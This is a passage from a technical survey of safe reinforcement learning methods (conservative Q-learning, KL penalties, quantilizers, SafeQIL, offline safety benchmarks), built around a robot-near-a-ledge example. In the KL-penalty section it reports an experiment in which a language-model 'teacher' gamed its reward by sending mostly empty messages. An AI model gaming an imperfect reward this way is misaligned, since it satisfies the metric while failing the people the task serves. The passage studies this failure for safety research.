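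α × [ ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

averaged over the record, where the sum covers all actions and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training pushes the sum down and the recorded action's value up.

In the earlier example of extrapolation error, the robot at 6 m had Q-values of −3 and −2 for its recorded moves and +2 for an untried, fatal 7 m move. The 7 m move makes up about 98% of the sum of exponentiated Q-values in CQL's penalty, so it receives the same share of the downward push. CQL can therefore correct this error without a model of which moves are dangerous.

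But it also raises the value of recorded moves, including a careless operator's 7 m move. Unlike a shield, it does not check actions after training, and it has no fallback for a state such as 8 m, where the ledge rule would stop. To handle a wet floor, it would need a wetness reading, a record of moves on wet floors, and a reward that penalises falls.

### Penalties for diverging from a trusted policy

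Another soft restriction penalises the difference between the new policy π and a reference policy β. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of

ln [ π(a|s) / β(a|s) ]

over the actions that the new policy takes. If the reference takes an action one time in 100 and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the reference never takes the action, the divergence is infinite. Developers have used this penalty when training language models with rewards, with the original text-predicting model as the reference.

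In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty can fail when the reference is only an imitation of the trusted policy. In a new situation, a careful imitator cannot be sure what the trusted policy would do, so it gives some probability to actions that policy would never take. Suppose the ledge robot's operator would never move 7 m from 6 m, but the imitator gives that move a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always makes the move then has a divergence of about 6.9 from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the operator.

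A more general theorem applies to an ideal imitator. After an event that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while diverging little from the imitator. The bound on this divergence is tightest when a short computer program can describe the event and the reward. It does not depend directly on the amount of training data, and more data helps very slowly because simple new events keep occurring. The theorem matters when the reward is imperfect and earning nearly all of it requires harmful behaviour.

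An experiment tested whether something similar happens in practice, using the language model Mixtral as both the reference policy and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the total divergence allowed per conversation was 10 or 20, the agent learnt to send mostly empty messages. Most of the allowed divergence was used in switching to silence, and staying silent afterwards added little.

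With a budget of 10, an agent can always do something that the reference does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5 rated the reference's conversations better than the budget-10 agent's 85% of the time and better than the budget-20 agent's 89% of the time. The failure was mild, and the researchers acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to test the full theory.

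They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it. The leftover probability becomes the chance of asking for help. Suppose three models of the operator remain plausible:

| Move from 6 m | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 40% | 29% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 m | 60% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
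| 7 m | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 22% |

If the true model is among the plausible ones, a limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as one on divergence from the operator. It therefore rules out the 7 m move completely, as the ledge rule does. Cohen and his co-authors had no practical way to compute the imitator for a large system, so they could not test it.

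On a wet floor, a divergence penalty protects the robot only if the reference policy can detect the water and shortens its moves.

### Sampling from the best part of a trusted distribution

Cohen and his co-authors name *quantilization* as a closely related approach. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by estimated value, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the actions' original probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so expected cost rises by at most the same factor if costs are never negative. With q = 0.1, for example, an expected cost of 0.0001 rises to at most 0.001.

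Suppose the operator's 100 recorded moves at 6 m include one careless 7 m move with an inflated Q-value. Copying the operator's frequencies leads to a fall 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the ten moves with the highest Q-values, so it falls 10% of the time. The ledge rule always takes the permitted move with the highest Q-value, so it falls every time.

The quantilizer's limit is also stricter than a KL limit of the same size. Its KL divergence from the trusted distribution is at most ln 10, or about 2.3. A policy limited only by a KL divergence of 2.3 could raise the probability of an action from 1 in 10,000 to 30%, whereas the quantilizer could raise it only to 1 in 1,000.

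The bound doesn't show whether the original level of harm was acceptable, and it applies to a single choice. After three choices in a row with q = 0.1, a particular harmful sequence can be up to 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Sampling whole plans avoids this multiplication but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans. That distribution must also be safe on wet floors, because a quantilizer may multiply any risk in the operator's habits there.

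### Learning constraints that nobody has stated

Designers cannot always write down what counts as harm, so Papadopoulos and Vouros try to infer it from demonstrations by people who completed a task safely. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, learns by trial and error from the task reward, with no signal for harm. A neural network estimates the probability p that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. In a state that seems unfamiliar, the system receives a penalty of ln p, which is about −0.7 for p = 0.5 and −4.6 for p = 0.01. Training also pushes down Q-values there if they exceed the value of the action in the closest demonstrated state.

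SafeQIL finds that state using *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two lists of readings and ignores their magnitudes. For the ledge robot, being 2 m from the edge at 1 m/s would count as identical to being 4 m away at 2 m/s. The published formula selects the state with the lowest similarity, although the text describes it as the closest.

Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The table compares SafeQIL with an imitation method and with a standard learner that ignores safety. The human demonstrators had a cost of zero on every task.

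| Task | Cost, SafeQIL | Cost, imitation | Cost, standard learner | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 34.2 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 29.3 | 34.0 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 70.1 | 98.2 | 299.3 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 57.2 | 88.0 | 245.4 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced costs by between 30% and 93% compared with the standard learner, but its costs stayed well above the demonstrators', and it earned less reward than they did on three tasks. Without the similarity search, its average cost on the first task fell slightly, to 30.3, but varied far more between runs.

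SafeQIL could learn to avoid ledges from safe drives alone. It would need demonstrations on wet floors to learn how to handle them, and a state that distinguishes wet floors from dry ones.

### What each method needs

| Method | Needed in advance | When it acts | What it guarantees | How it fails | Needed for a wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions only | Clean record, similarity measure, fallback | Before each action | Every action outside the fallback has a precedent in a similar state | The precedent is harmful, or the state omits something | Wetness reading and a fallback that works on wet floors |
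| Cost limit (Lagrangian, CPO) | Observable cost and a limit | Training | Average cost close to or below the limit | Single disasters, and accidents during training | Wetness reading and training on wet floors |
| Safety layer or projection | Model of danger or set of safe actions | Before each action | No violations if the model is correct | The model is wrong | A model that includes wet floors |
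| RECREG | Definition of unsafe states, plus a model or many trials | Before each action | Low total probability of an unsafe state | Poor estimates early in learning | The same, and a backup policy that works on wet floors |
| ShieldPPO | Discrete states and labels for harmful actions | Before each action | No recorded mistake happens twice | Each mistake can happen once | Wetness reading, and still one fall per fatal move |
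| Conservative Q-learning | Record with rewards | Training | Cautious value estimates | Harmful recorded actions, unfamiliar states | Wetness reading, wet-floor data and a penalty for falls |
| KL penalty or limit | Reference policy | Training | With a firm limit, bounded divergence from the reference | The imitator leaves harmful actions possible | A reference that is safe on wet floors |
| Quantilizer | Trusted distribution with low expected cost | Each choice | Expected cost at most 1/q times the original | Risks multiply over repeated choices | A distribution that is safe on wet floors |
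| SafeQIL | Safe demonstrations and a task reward | Training | None when its safety estimate is a probability | Costs well above the demonstrators' | Wetness reading and wet-floor demonstrations |

Every method in the table needs information about wet floors. A model of danger can use it most efficiently, because one correct value of g adjusts every move, whereas the restriction needs separate precedents for wet floors. The restriction has an advantage when nobody has gathered such data but the robot can detect the water. It can then treat the wet floor as unknown and stop, while a learned model may extrapolate from dry floors and make a confident but wrong prediction.

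### Results on safe offline benchmarks

Researchers now compare many offline safety methods on DSRL, a collection of records for 38 simulated tasks with robots, drones and cars. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods on 26 of these tasks. A method passed a task if its average cost stayed within the limit. On the reward scale, 0 is the worst run in the record and 1 is the best.

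| Method | Approach | Tasks within the cost limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | Imitates the whole record | 0 of 26 | 0.53 |
| BCQ-Lag | BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier | 1 of 26 | 0.60 |
| COptiDICE | Limits the policy's expected cost | 2 of 26 | 0.50 |
| CDT | Predicts actions for a chosen reward and cost | 10 of 26 | 0.49 |
| CPQ | Penalises unsafe and unrecorded actions | 12 of 26 | 0.09 |
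| LSPC | Generates actions like the better recorded ones | 15 of 26 | 0.51 |
| FISOR | Estimates whether safety is still possible | 26 of 26 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | Same estimate, with a faster action generator | 26 of 26 | 0.46 |

Plain copying failed on every task because the records contain unsafe runs as well as safe ones. This is strong evidence that staying close to past behaviour is not enough when nobody has removed the unsafe runs. BCQ-Lag, which adds a penalty for average cost, passed only one task.

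FOCAL, a method by Keswani and his co-authors, learns to stay near recorded actions in every state, but its goal depends on how dangerous the state is. It estimates from the record whether any policy could still avoid every violation from that state. If so, it tries to increase reward, and if not, it tries to reduce the harm. Before acting, it generates several candidate actions, discards those it rates as unsafe and takes the best of the rest. If it rates them all as unsafe, it takes the least dangerous one.

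A method can pass these tests even if some violations occurred, because the limits allow an average cost of 5 or 10 per episode, depending on the task. On one car-driving task, FOCAL's average cost was 65% of the limit, but the reported spread between its three training runs implies that one of them reached almost twice the limit.

Other recent work looks more closely at which past runs to trust. *DexDICE* (2026) learns from ten safe demonstrations, ten high-scoring ones and the full record, without using rewards or costs in training. It met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. Its support constraint did better than matching the distribution of safe behaviour, which pulled the policy towards safe but mediocre actions. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects runs for a system to learn from and certifies the selection as safe where it can. Otherwise it returns a conservative selection marked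 as uncertified. A restriction to recorded actions could use the same kind of check to filter its record.

Nobody seems to have run the restriction on these tasks. Keswani and colleagues did not compare any method that looks up the nearest recorded state, as PI-SRL and PRDC do. The baselines in *Certified Safety Curation*, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) do not include one either. Dadashi and colleagues compared a nearest-pair method with CQL, but they measured only reward. SafeQIL comes closer because its tasks measure safety, but it uses the nearest demonstrated state to cap Q-values, not to decide which actions to permit.

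A fair test of the restriction would also need a fallback for each task, which a record of past actions alone does not provide. The results would have to include how often the fallback took over, because a controller that relied on it at almost every step could satisfy the constraint while learning nothing.
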